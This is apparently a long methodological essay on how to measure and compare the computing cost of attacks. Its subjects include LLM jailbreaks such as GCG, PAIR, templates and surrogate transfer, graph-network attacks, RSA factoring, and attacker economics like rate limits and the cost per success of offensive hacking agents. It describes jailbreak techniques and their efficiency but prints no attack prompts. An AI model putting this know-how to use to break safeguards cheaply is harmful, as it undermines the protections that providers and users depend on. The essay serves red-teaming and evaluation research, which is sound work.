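When Qwen2.5 grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the compute needed to reach 50% risk on HarmBench rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG much better but remain almost as vulnerable to templates as smaller ones.

However, the compute to 50% risk also rises if a model takes more compute to run. The largest of these models has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each token takes about 15 times as many operations. If GCG needed the same number of steps against both, its compute would rise about 15-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.3 is a better estimate of the extra work that resistance causes. GCG's success rate after ten steps also fell from 99% to 73%, which is more direct evidence that the larger model is harder to break.

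The 2.8-fold increase for templates, by contrast, is surprisingly small. The larger model has to process each template too, so compute should have risen about 15-fold unless most of it came from something else. The most likely source is the judge, because its size stays the same.

The JailbreakBench figures for templates are 8.5, 14.9 and 23.2 TFLOPs for targets of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. These figures lie close to a straight line that reaches about 7.4 TFLOPs at a target size of zero. On this rough estimate, about seven-eighths of the computation for the smallest model does not depend on the target. Without that fixed part, the computation would rise from about 1 TFLOP to 16, which is much closer to GCG's pattern.

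This estimate is consistent with the 8-billion-parameter judge that Ehghaghi and colleagues used. The judge's input consists of fixed instructions, at most 1,000 characters of the request and at most 1,500 characters of the answer. That comes to roughly 300 to 1,000 tokens, depending on the length of the answer, or 5 to 16 TFLOPs per verdict. With a 2,000-token input, one verdict would take 32 TFLOPs, which is larger than ten of the totals in the table.

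### Whether the attacker pays for judging

When an attack's helper uses a judge's verdict on the last prompt to choose the next one, as PAIR's does in these experiments, the judge's operations count toward the attack's total. If a judge only scores the final answers for the researchers, an attacker would not need it, so its operations count as part of the experiment and not the attack.

Whether to count the judge's computation is harder to decide for the template attack, because the judge's verdict does not change the next template but does end the run after a success. An attacker with thousands of requests might need an automatic judge to detect that success, while an attacker with a single request could read the answers. When the target is small, the judge can account for most of the total computation, so a comparison should report the judge's share separately.

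Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, follow a similar rule. They count the operations of every model used to find the jailbreak, including a judge if the attack uses one. The total therefore depends on how the attack works and not on how carefully the researchers check its results.

A smaller judge can also make an attack look more efficient while making its results less reliable. If the judge wrongly counts many harmless answers as successes, the success count rises, and the attack uses fewer FLOPs because it stops earlier.

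### The units of average efficiency

Ehghaghi and colleagues add a measure called average efficiency to compare attacks that never reach 50% risk. Their formula computes the average height of the risk-compute curve, but their tables contain a different quantity.

A curve's average height is a share of requests, so it has no units. If a curve stays at 40% from zero to 100 TFLOPs, its average height is 0.4, and it would still be 0.4 if the axis were in billions of operations. The tables instead give risk per TFLOP, which would become a thousand times smaller with that change of axis. For GCG against the Tulu3 base model, the JailbreakBench table gives 0.0085, which can't be the average height of a curve that ends at 100%.

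The published average efficiency values behave like success divided by computation. In the 24 cases where the JailbreakBench table gives both average efficiency and a finite compute to 50% risk, their product is between 0.41 and 0.59. Average efficiency is therefore close to 0.5 divided by the compute to 50% risk, and adds little information when that compute is also reported.

Average efficiency is more useful when neither attack reaches a 50% success rate. Against the SFT version of Tulu3, PAIR succeeded on 40% of the JailbreakBench requests and GCG on 34%, but PAIR's average efficiency was about five times as high. However, the measure has the usual weaknesses of an efficiency ratio.

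### Fitting success to compute

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) summarizes the whole curve with a formula. It covers four families of attack: optimization; self-refinement, in which a language model rewrites its own earlier prompts; sampling, which chooses the best of many tries; and genetic search, which combines and alters the most promising prompts.

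The researchers fitted a saturating exponential to each attack's results. A simple curve of this kind is

success = S × (1 − e^(−C/τ))

where C is the compute used, S is the highest success the attack approaches and τ determines how quickly it gets there. If S is 80% and τ is 100 TFLOPs, the attack reaches 51% after 100 TFLOPs, 69% after 200 and 79% after 400. It needs 98 TFLOPs to reach 50%. With an S of 45%, it would never get that far.

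Unlike a single ratio, the two parameters separate an attack's speed from its ceiling. Wang and colleagues found that attacks that rewrite prompts were generally more compute-efficient than optimization-based attacks. To find out why, they started both kinds from the same state and found that the rewriting attacks' next changes improved the prompt more. Attacks also usually succeeded more easily on requests for misinformation than on other harmful requests, so the mix of requests in a benchmark affects the estimate of how much compute an attack needs.

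A short experiment can produce a misleading fitted ceiling. In the earlier example of unequal difficulty, attack P broke 87% of requests after 100 tries and 96% after 1,000. A curve that leveled off at 87% might fit the first 100 tries well, but it would predict no further successes. Halder and colleagues found that success can follow a power law or an exponential depending on the attack and the model, so researchers have to test the shape of the curve before they use it to predict success rates at larger budgets.

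Researchers who stay within the range of their data don't need to choose a formula. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, draw straight lines between successive iterations to estimate the FLOPs an attack needs for a given success rate. If an attack reaches 48% after 100 TFLOPs and 52% after 120, the estimate for 50% is 110 TFLOPs. Howe et al. found that success rose smoothly with attack compute for both undefended models and models trained on adversarial examples.

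Their experience also shows that operation counts can be wrong even for an open model. When an evaluation ran on several graphics processors, a programming error sometimes left out FLOPs, which affected one task for their 11.6-billion-parameter model. They corrected the total by assuming that the same number of attack iterations should take the same share of training compute at every model size. This assumption is reasonable, but the corrected figure is an estimate based on the other models.

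### Stored attacks and preparation

Boreiko and colleagues measured attack costs in FLOPs before Ehghaghi and colleagues did, as part of a threat model that also requires prompts to resemble ordinary text. Their filter rejects any prompt that contains a stretch of text with too many rare pairs of adjacent tokens. It uses pair frequencies from a trillion-token collection and accepts 99.9% of ordinary text.

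They adapted five attacks to this filter and tested them on ten models with 300 HarmBench requests. PRS, which tries random changes to part of a prompt, had an average success rate of 82%, compared with 24% for GCG and 13% for PAIR. PRS also needed the least computation for its results, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that rewriting attacks are more efficient.

Part of the explanation may be that PRS starts from a ready-made template and a string of tokens from earlier work, and the FLOPs total leaves out the work of finding them. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In the extreme case, an attacker who looks up a finished jailbreak in a stored list appears to use zero FLOPs. The hand-written templates that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested have a similar advantage over GCG, which has to find its text during the test.

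Boreiko and colleagues reply that ready-made prompts lose their value quickly because developers are likely to protect newer models against them. That is a reason to count the preparation and, as with Hellman's table, to divide it among the uses. If P is the compute for preparation, c is the compute for each use and m is the number of uses, then

compute per use = P/m + c

Suppose preparing a template takes 50,000 TFLOPs and each use takes 10. Another attack needs no preparation but takes 90 TFLOPs per request, and both succeed equally often.

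| Requests | Prepared attack, TFLOPs per request | Rival, TFLOPs per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,010 | 90 |
| 100 | 510 | 90 |
| 200 | 260 | 90 |
| 625 | 90 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 90 |

The prepared attack needs less computation than its rival only if the attacker uses it more than 625 times. If the target's developer blocks the template after 300 uses, the prepared attack takes about 177 TFLOPs per use, which is more than the rival takes.

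Dividing preparation by the number of test requests would make the result depend on the benchmark's size. In this example, the same attack takes 510 TFLOPs per request on a benchmark with 100 requests and 260 on one with 200. A paper can avoid this by reporting P and c separately and letting readers choose the number of uses.

Some attacks keep learning during the test, which makes P harder to measure. He et al. mention recent systems that store skills from one request and reuse them on later ones. Work done on early requests then helps with later ones, so changing the order could change the compute recorded for each. Only the total for the whole sequence includes all the work done during the test, but it leaves out any learning done beforehand.

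### Preparing an attack on a smaller model

An attacker can also do the preparation on a different model, called a surrogate. GCG needs gradients, which a closed target doesn't provide, but an attacker can run it on an open model and send the finished prompt to the target.

If the search processes 100,000 tokens, it takes 1,600 TFLOPs on the target, which has 8 billion parameters, and only 100 TFLOPs on a surrogate with half a billion. Trying the resulting prompt on the target adds about 8 TFLOPs. Searching on the surrogate therefore needs about a fifteenth as much computation in total, and only one response from the target.

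Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 0.5B as the surrogate and Qwen3 8B as the target. The transferred prompts succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The success rate rose quickly at first and then leveled off, which suggests that more work on the surrogate would not have helped much. The researchers did not report a direct GCG attack on Qwen3 8B, so their results don't show how much computation the transfer saved or how many successes it lost.

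The closest comparison is with the direct attack on Qwen3 4B. On JailbreakBench, the transferred attack had three times the average efficiency of the direct attack, but broke only 6% of requests, while the direct attack broke 28%. An attacker who needs any one of many requests to succeed might prefer the transferred attack, but it would be a poor choice for someone who has to break most of them.

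### When more computation counts as protection

Ehghaghi and colleagues treat a defense as an improvement if it doubles the FLOPs an attacker needs, even if the final success rate stays the same. Boreiko and colleagues are more skeptical. They compared their word-frequency filter with one that uses a language model to judge how natural a prompt looks. PRS had a 62% success rate against both, but the median attack took 5.17 × 10¹⁶ operations against the word-frequency filter and 2.34 × 10¹⁷ against the language-model filter, about 4.5 times as many.

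Boreiko and colleagues think the extra protection is illusory. An attacker must run a large model for every trial against the language-model filter, so researchers with limited budgets may give up and conclude that the defense works. Boreiko and colleagues prefer a filter that takes little compute to attack, because researchers can then find the remaining weaknesses.

For a company that wants to keep real attackers out, a 4.5-fold increase is still worth something, but the absolute numbers matter more. On a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations a second, the median attack would take about 39 minutes instead of nine. (Actual speeds can be much lower, because arithmetic isn't the only thing that takes time.) At $2 an hour, the computation costs $1.30 instead of 29 cents. The extra dollar would hardly deter anyone who wanted one particular answer, though it might matter to someone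 who needed a million answers.

### Unknown model sizes and separate limits

The formulas for FLOPs require the target model's number of parameters, which most companies don't publish for their closed models. He et al. therefore consider FLOPs unsuitable as the only basis for comparing black-box attacks. Researchers can still calculate how large the target model would have to be for one attack to use less computation than another.

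Suppose attack A makes 20 calls to the target model, while attack B makes five calls to the target and 50 to an attacker model with 7 billion parameters. Every call involves 1,000 tokens. If the target has N billion parameters, A takes 40N TFLOPs and B takes 10N + 700, so B needs less computation when N is above about 23. Researchers who are confident that a closed model has more than 23 billion parameters can therefore rank the two attacks by computation without knowing its exact size.

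Even a published size can be misleading, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. The formula should count only the parameters in use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has about 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion per token. With the total number in the formula, A takes 4,680 TFLOPs and B takes 1,870. With the number in use, A takes about 200 and B about 750, so the ranking reverses.

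Comparing attacks by total FLOPs also assumes that an attacker can exchange one resource for another. For the same number of tokens, one response from a 70-billion-parameter target counts as much as ten from a 7-billion-parameter helper. Two attacks with equal FLOPs may therefore need very different amounts of access to the target, as He and colleagues object. An attacker whose account allows only 20 target calls can't substitute extra helper calls for a 21st.

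## How hardware and code change measured time and memory

Running time and memory use vary between computers, but an operation count does not. In AttackBench, implementations of the same attack differed greatly in speed even on one type of machine. The first dispute about computing cost is therefore whether time and memory measurements describe the attack at all, or only the computer and code used to run it.

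### Why the same attack takes different times

A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of small arithmetic units, while an ordinary processor (CPU) has at most a few dozen cores, each more flexible. Attacks on neural networks usually run much faster on a GPU, but only if they give it enough work at once. Suppose a GPU takes 5 milliseconds to run a classifier on one image and 20 milliseconds on a batch of 100. The time per image is 5 milliseconds when images are run one at a time and 0.2 milliseconds when they are run in batches of 100.

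Running several attacks at once also makes the time per attack ambiguous. If an attack takes 60 seconds alone and four copies take 100 seconds together, a paper could truthfully report 60, 100 or 25 seconds per attack.

Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the memory they need and often speeds up the arithmetic. It can also weaken an attack, because very small gradients round to zero. A paper should therefore report an attack's running time and success rate at the same precision.

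Some software compiles an attack into faster machine code before running it. If compiling takes 60 seconds and saves one millisecond per iteration, it saves time overall only after 60,000 iterations. Even without compilation, the first run is usually slow because the program has to load libraries and set aside memory. If this warm-up takes two seconds, an attack that takes half a second per image will appear to take 2.5 seconds per image in a test on one image and 0.52 seconds in a test on 100.

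Measured time can be wrong because a program typically submits work to the GPU and continues without waiting for the result. Unless the timing code waits for the GPU to finish, it records only the time taken to submit the work.

If an attack stops at its first success, its running time also depends on the target, because the attack succeeds sooner against a weak model. In a batch, how much time early stopping saves depends on the code. Suppose 127 of 128 images need 10 iterations and the last needs 1,000. A program that removes finished images from the batch runs 990 of its 1,000 iterations on a single image, while a simpler program that keeps them processes all 128 images in every iteration.

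### A step that passes don't count

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on models that classify rows of data, such as the measured features of a website. The entries in a row must be consistent. For example, if all of a page's links are empty, 20% of them can't lead to other sites. An attack that ignores such rules may fool the model with a row that no real website could produce.

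CaFA works out the rules from a sample of data before the attack begins. For each row, it uses gradients to find a change that fools the model. A constraint solver, which is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions, then adjusts the result to fit the rules. The solver is a bottleneck, but a count of forward and backward passes doesn't include its search.

Suppose the gradient stage takes half a second on the GPU and the solver takes 20 seconds on the CPU. A GPU that is twice as fast would reduce the total from 20.5 seconds to 20.25, while a CPU that is twice as fast would reduce it to 10.5. An attack that runs entirely on the GPU would take half as long with the faster GPU but gain little or nothing from the faster CPU, so the ranking of the two attacks by time could depend on whether the GPU or the CPU is newer.

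Ben-Tov and colleagues report that CaFA is markedly faster than other attacks with competitive success rates, where a success has to fool the model and also satisfy the rules. Pass counts could not have established this. (The "cost" in the paper's full title is the number and size of the changes to the data, not computing.)

### Equal FLOPs, unequal time

Dehghani and co-authors argued in *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) that the usual measures of a model's efficiency, such as parameter count, FLOPs and speed, can rank models differently. They noted that FLOPs don't reflect how much of the work can run in parallel or how long it takes to fetch data from memory.

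To see the effect of parallel work, consider two attacks that each run a classifier 1,000 times per image, at 10 billion operations per run. The sequential attack needs the result of each run before it can start the next. The parallel attack tries 1,000 independent changes in ten batches of 100. Both use 10 TFLOPs per image. With the GPU described above, and a CPU that performs 100 billion operations a second, the times are:

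| Attack | One image, GPU | 100 images, GPU | One image, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Parallel | 0.2 seconds | 20 seconds | 100 seconds |

On the GPU, the parallel attack is 25 times faster than the sequential attack for one image. It is no faster for 100 images, because the sequential attack can then run each step on all of them together. On the CPU, there is no difference in speed. A claim that one attack is 25 times faster is therefore incomplete without the processor and the number of images.

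Fetching data matters most for language models. A model with 8 billion parameters occupies 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a GPU has to fetch all of them to write one token. This takes 8 milliseconds at two terabytes a second, while the arithmetic takes only 0.16 milliseconds if the GPU performs 100 trillion operations a second. When the model reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens together, so the GPU fetches the parameters only once. Reading 500 tokens and writing 500 tokens both require 8 trillion operations, but reading takes about 0.08 seconds and writing takes 4 seconds.

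This can change the comparison between GCG and attacks that use a helper model. In the earlier example, one step of GCG needed about as much arithmetic as 25 attempts with a helper. Suppose the helper and the target each write 300 tokens per attempt and the judge answers with a single word. On the same hardware, an attempt takes nearly five seconds, almost all of it spent writing. A step of GCG mostly reads candidate prompts and takes about eight seconds, which is less time than two attempts. The gap would widen again if the attacker worked on many requests at once, because the GPU could write a token for each of them every time it fetched the parameters.

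### Measuring memory

"Peak memory" can refer to several figures. PyTorch, a widely used software library, reports both the memory its data currently occupies and the larger amount it has reserved from the GPU for reuse. System tools show the use of the whole process, which also includes the libraries themselves. Here are made-up figures for two attacks:

| Measure of peak memory | Attack A | Attack B | A ÷ B |
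|---|---|---|---|
| Allocated to data | 300 MB | 100 MB | 3.0 |
| Reserved by the software | 500 MB | 200 MB | 2.5 |
| Whole process | 900 MB | 600 MB | 1.5 |

All three rows are correct, but they give very different impressions of how much more memory A needs. The allocated figure is the best measure of the attack's own memory use, while the whole-process figure determines whether the attack fits on a particular card. Sometimes the whole-process figure has almost no relation to what the attack uses. The JAX library, for instance, reserves three-quarters of the GPU's memory by default when it starts. Overhead may also explain most of the memory reported for AdvBandit, whose networks and matrices should need very little.

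Measured memory also depends on whether it includes the target model. If a language model occupies 16 gigabytes and two attacks add 1 and 4 gigabytes, the totals are 17 and 20. Anyone who has to run the model needs to know the totals, but the added memory shows more clearly how the attacks differ. If the target runs on somebody else's computers, the attacker doesn't need the 16 gigabytes.

GPU memory figures also leave out the computer's main memory, where a program like CaFA's solver would normally keep its data. A tool that checks memory use once a second can miss a peak that lasts a tenth of a second.

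An attack can also use less memory by doing more computation. To calculate gradients, a program normally stores every layer's results during the forward pass and uses them in the backward pass. Suppose a network has 64 layers whose results take 100 megabytes each, or 6.4 gigabytes in total. The program could instead store the results of every eighth layer and recompute the others, eight at a time, when it needs them. It would then need to store only about 16 layers' results at a time, or 1.6 gigabytes.

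Saving this memory requires roughly one more forward pass per iteration. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, each iteration takes four units of time instead of three. The attack finds the same adversarial examples, but its success per megabyte quadruples and its success per second falls by a quarter. Researchers who report only one of these ratios can therefore improve it by changing a setting.

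### Attacks on graph networks under one protocol

A graph neural network classifies items partly by their connections, for instance scientific papers by the papers they cite. An attacker can add or remove a few connections so that the network misclassifies a chosen item. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) tested six published attacks and a simple baseline on six datasets, using one type of GPU and a common procedure. The study took 453,461 training runs, 78% of them to choose settings for the models.

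The benchmark divides running time into training a surrogate model, preparing the attack and carrying it out. This separates work that an attacker may be able to reuse from work that every new target requires. Peak memory ranged from under 40 megabytes to over 400. At this scale, the comparison depends heavily on how memory is measured. If the software itself used another 400 megabytes in every run, measuring the whole process would shrink a tenfold difference to less than twofold.

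Ngo and colleagues stopped any computation that took more than 120 hours. On the largest dataset, which has 169,343 papers, only the baseline and two published attacks, SGA and PR-BCD, finished. SGA was the strongest. With a single changed connection, it caused a standard network to misclassify 36.7% of the chosen papers, compared with 23.3% for PR-BCD and 16.0% for the baseline. Nettack, the best attack overall on the smaller citation datasets, is missing from this comparison because it didn't finish.

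The researchers blame the attacks' poor scalability rather than a lack of computing power, since they had several GPUs with 44 gigabytes of memory each. This is plausible, but missing a time limit doesn't show whether the method scales poorly or the code is slow. Suppose an attack's running time grows with the square of the number of papers, and it takes two hours on the dataset with 19,717 papers. It would need about 148 hours on the largest dataset and miss the limit, but it would finish in about 74 hours if its code were twice as fast.

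The common protocol also changed the attacks' measured success. Earlier studies often chose targets by the model's confidence in them, plus some at random. Ngo and colleagues added the items with the most connections, and the attacks succeeded on only 5% to 28% of these when there was no defense. Most earlier studies also attacked networks with fixed settings. Choosing the settings properly changed SGA's success against one type of network by about 15 percentage points on average.

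The baseline uses no gradients and very little computation. It was the least effective attack on undefended networks for datasets in which connected items tend to belong to the same category. On the same kind of data with defenses in place, it caused the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 tests where the attacker altered the data after training. Some of these wins are weak evidence that it is the better attack. With one changed connection against the GNNGuard defense, it led by 6.5% to 4.3% on one dataset, but its results had a spread of 4.6 points. Still, the more complex attacks had no clear advantage in these tests to justify their extra computation.

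### The factoring records of September 2026

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. In 1991, the company RSA published a list of such products and challenged people to factor them. The public record for factoring one stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it rose to 862 and then 896 within 16 days. The people who set both new records adapted existing software to GPUs with the help of AI coding agents.

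| Number | Size | Completed | Reported computing | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | 2020 | 2,700 CPU core-years | A few months |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | September 3, 2026 | 4,900 GPU-days | About two weeks |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | September 19, 2026 | 30 GPU-years | Ten days |

*RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier on Security, 2020) gives the 2020 figures in terms of a particular Intel processor. The team that factored RSA-250 used CADO-NFS, an open-source program for the number field sieve, the standard method for factoring numbers of this size.

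Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition used the same method and program for RSA-260 but moved the heaviest calculations to GPUs. He published a technical account on September 9. According to kjfriedo's summary, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, the computation would have cost about $414,000 at the prices Lu assumed, roughly $3.50 per GPU-hour. Cognition's agent Devin helped write and optimize the GPU code, tune the settings and organize the runs.

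In *RSA-896*, Stephen Weis of Anthropic (2026) published the factors of the larger number and credited Claude with helping to find them. In *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Eisele (2026) cites Weis for the figures of ten days and 30 GPU-years. Ivezic (2026) notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the GPUs were otherwise idle.

Dividing 2,700 core-years by 13.4 GPU-years gives about 200, but this ratio doesn't measure how much more efficient the attack became between the first two records, because a GPU and a CPU core are very different machines and RSA-260 is the harder number. In *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, told Hall that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computing as RSA-250. On the 2020 processors, that would be about 8,100 core-years.

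The two totals also cover different work. The RSA-250 figure combines 2,450 core-years of sieving and 250 of matrix calculations. The RSA-260 figure also includes 643 GPU-days spent choosing good polynomials for the sieve. Without that stage, RSA-260 took about 4,280 GPU-days, or 11.7 GPU-years. Each GPU therefore did the work of about 700 of the older cores.

That factor combines newer hardware with better code and settings. The gain in money was much smaller because a GPU costs far more than a CPU core. kjfriedo reports that Lu estimated the practical cost of sieving fell about tenfold compared with the best previously public methods. None of that saving came from a new factoring algorithm, so if someone had published a new algorithm on GPUs that August and compared it with the existing CPU program, a tenfold saving could have come entirely from the hardware and programming.

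Even GPU-years aren't a fixed unit, since GPUs differ in speed. RSA-896 took about 2.2 times as many GPU-years as RSA-260. It is another ten digits longer, so if the difficulty tripled again, the computation was more efficient than Lu's. The reason could be better code or faster GPUs.

GPU availability also distorts elapsed time. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026) summarizes a fuller version of Weis's account, in which low-priority jobs ran on up to 2,048 GPUs between other work. The calculation used thirty GPU-years in ten days, an average of about 1,100 GPUs. If all 2,048 had run without interruption and the work had divided perfectly, it would have taken a little over five days.

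The hardware and code made a practical difference even though the method stayed the same. Weis considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organizations with large numbers of GPUs, according to technews. However, Weis does not regard the result as a meaningful speedup of the number field sieve or as a threat to the 2,048-bit keys in common use.

### The case for elapsed time

Elapsed time includes the time an attacker spends waiting for the solver, for data from memory and for tokens generated one by one, and nobody has to decide in advance which operations to count. For example, of the lattice sieves in the Kyber dispute, the one with fewer logic operations in theory was much slower in practice at the sizes tested. Elapsed time also determines whether an attack is usable when the target allows only a few milliseconds for a response.

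These arguments are convincing when the question is what someone can do with existing software on a particular machine. They are weaker when a paper claims that its method is better than another, because the time may depend mostly on who wrote the faster program. Reporting operation counts alongside the time helps separate the method from its implementation. If one attack uses half the FLOPs of another but takes twice as long, a reader knows to look at the code and the amount of parallel work.

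Elapsed times are much easier to compare when every attack runs alone on the same machine and the timer either includes warm-up and compilation for all attacks or excludes them for all. Repeating the measurements on a second machine is a useful check, since the sequential and parallel attacks above would take the same time on a CPU but differ 25-fold on a GPU.

The researchers should also tune the code of every attack, including the older ones. Moving a program to GPUs could once take a specialist months, but coding agents have made that work considerably easier, as the factoring records show. There is now less excuse for comparing a new GPU program with an old CPU one. If tuning every attack is still impractical, the researchers can at least state which ones they optimized.

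Finally, one run isn't enough. Suppose two attacks have these running times in seconds:

| Attack | Five runs | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3, 14.9 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| Second | 10.5, 10.6, 10.7, 10.8, 10.9 | 10.7 | 10.7 |

The first attack has a lower median time but a higher mean. If another user's job caused the 14.9-second run, the researchers should repeat that run on an idle machine. If the attack occasionally needs a longer search, they should keep the slow run in the results, because an attacker with a 12-second deadline would need to know that the attack can exceed it.

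## Which resource limits a real attacker

Even when researchers agree on how to measure each resource, two attacks can rank differently by money, time and access. The second dispute about computing cost is therefore over which resource to compare attacks by. One answer is the resource a real attacker would run out of first.

If an attack uses the same amount of each resource on every attempt, then

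attempts possible = the smallest of (amount available ÷ amount used per attempt)

Suppose an attacker's account allows 200 target calls, and each attempt takes one call. Each attempt with Attack A costs 5 cents and has a 0.5% chance of success. Attack B uses a larger helper model, which raises the cost to 50 cents and the chance to 2%.

| Attacker's money | Attempts with A | Chance of success with A | Attempts with B | Chance of success with B |
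|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 200 | 63% | 20 | 33% |
| $50 | 200 | 63% | 100 | 87% |

An attacker with $50 who uses A runs out of calls with $40 unspent, so making A cheaper would not help this attacker. With B, the attacker runs out of money first in both cases, so a lower price would make B stronger.

### What a success is worth

The work factor, the effort needed to break a system, matters because many attackers want a return on that effort. For them, an attack is worthwhile only if the average cost of a success, c/p, is less than its value to them, V.

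Suppose a fraudster gains $20 from each success. Each attempt costs $1 and works 10% of the time, so a success costs $10 on average. A defense that raises the cost of an attempt to $3 raises the average cost of a success to $30, and the fraudster gives up. The success rate per attempt is still 10%, so a table of success rates would show no benefit from the defense.

The benefit may not last, because computing gets cheaper. If the cost of an attempt halves every year, the $30 falls below $20 after about seven months. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, says something similar about AI agents, whose prohibitively expensive capabilities may become accessible as the price per token falls.

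Attackers also share tools, so one person's expensive search can give thousands of others a nearly free attack. V also varies enormously. Wei notes in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that ransomware alone brings in more than $1 billion a year, which makes it worthwhile for criminals to pay for computing. A government that wants a particular secret may not care about profit.

These objections weaken the economic argument but don't refute it. A defense that only delays misuse still gives other people time to prepare. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders know about or anticipate a capability and when malicious users can put it to practical use.

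### Calls and accounts

A provider's rate limit makes attacks that need more calls take longer. At ten calls a minute, an attack that needs 100 calls takes at least ten minutes, which would deter few attackers, while a search that needs 128,000 calls takes almost nine days.

Account closures change the comparison in a different way, because some attacks are easier to notice than others. Let p be the chance that a call succeeds, and q the chance that the provider closes the account after a failed call. The chance of a success before the account closes is

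p ÷ (p + q − pq)

Here are two hypothetical attacks:

| | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per call | 5% | 2% |
| Chance of closure after a failed call | 20% | 1% |
| Average calls per success | 20 | 50 |
| Average accounts per success | 4.8 | 1.5 |

X is better for an attacker who can open accounts freely, and Y is better for one who has to verify an identity for each account. A benchmark that counts only target calls would rank X first for both.

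Some targets don't allow a second try. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stateful targets, which retain the effects of earlier attempts, from non-stateful ones, which an attacker can reset or copy. A login page that locks an account after several failures is stateful. A program file on the attacker's own computer is non-stateful, and no provider can limit attempts on it.

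### Five ways to use eight GPU-hours

The same Princeton-led study measured how much an attacker could improve an AI agent with a budget of eight hours on an Nvidia H100 GPU, which cost less than $36 at the cloud prices the researchers used. They call the range of possible improvements a "bubble" of risk around the original model.

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model, and its main test was 36 problems from a hacking competition for high-school students. It received no outside help, such as hints or a stronger model. Wei and colleagues tried five ways of using the computing time:

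| Method | When the computing happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Try the same problem again | During the attack | Substantial gain, with diminishing returns |
| Allow more steps per attempt | During the attack | Substantial gain, but the agent often got stuck repeating a command |
| Rewrite the prompt after each failure | During the attack | Largest gain within the budget |
| Train the model on its own successes | Before the attack | Better results on new problems after training on only 33 successful runs |
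| Let the model redesign the agent's procedure | Before the attack | Upward trend, but results varied a lot between versions |

The original agent solved 58% of the problems on a single attempt. The best method raised this by more than 40%, to above 81%.

Part of this gain comes from a change in what counts as success. The 58% is for one attempt, while the results for repeated attempts and rewritten prompts count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Counting any success is appropriate for a non-stateful target, since a real attacker could also keep trying and would know when an attempt had worked. It is not appropriate for a stateful target, where the attacker may have only one chance.

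Against stateful targets, an attacker can use computing beforehand to train the model or improve its procedure on similar problems. But those methods need practice problems and many test runs, so they are less attractive on a small budget. Locking an account after a few failures therefore limits the number of guesses and also prevents the attacker from using the methods that improved the agent most for the least computing.

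### The price of a run

Newer agents can make good use of much larger budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a study with the security company Irregular, reports what runs cost. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular limited runs to 1,000 turns, and its average cost per run was under $1 for easier challenges and up to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

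Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million to save a few dollars per run would have concluded that the models couldn't solve them.

The study recommends calculating the cost per success at several limits. It expects this cost to fall at first and then rise, as in these invented figures, where a million tokens cost 20 cents and every run uses its full allowance:

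| Limit in tokens | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $0.20 | 0.2% | $100 |
| 5 million | $1 | 10% | $10 |
| 10 million | $2 | 25% | $8 |
| 50 million | $10 | 40% | $25 |

A very low limit wastes money because the agent has to explore before it can succeed. At a very high limit, much of the money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. Huang's proof that retries never lower the average cost per success doesn't apply here because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. The limit with the lowest average cost per success suits an attacker with many similar targets, but someone who needs to break one particular target may go well beyond it.

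These are costs of test runs, so they leave out the risk of arrest, the purchase of accounts and any human work to prepare the attack. That work can also reduce the computing that an attack needs. AISI's trends report describes two weeks of experiments on the software around a model, such as its instructions and tools. With the best version of that software, the agent reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimized version needed.

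At that rate, a run that originally cost $10 would cost $1.30. If the two weeks of work cost $10,000, an attacker would need about 1,150 runs to recover that cost. A small-scale attacker would be better off buying more tokens, while a large criminal group would save money by paying the specialist.

### The strength of the helper

Two attacks can make the same number of calls and still differ greatly in resources if one has a better helper model. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of helper and target models with PAIR, TAP and two other jailbreak methods. PAIR had 25 attempts per request, and the other methods had similar budgets. The researchers first removed the helpers' tendency to refuse, so that refusals wouldn't be mistaken for a lack of skill.

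The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They fitted this curve to the results for most of the targets:

ln(s/(1 − s)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

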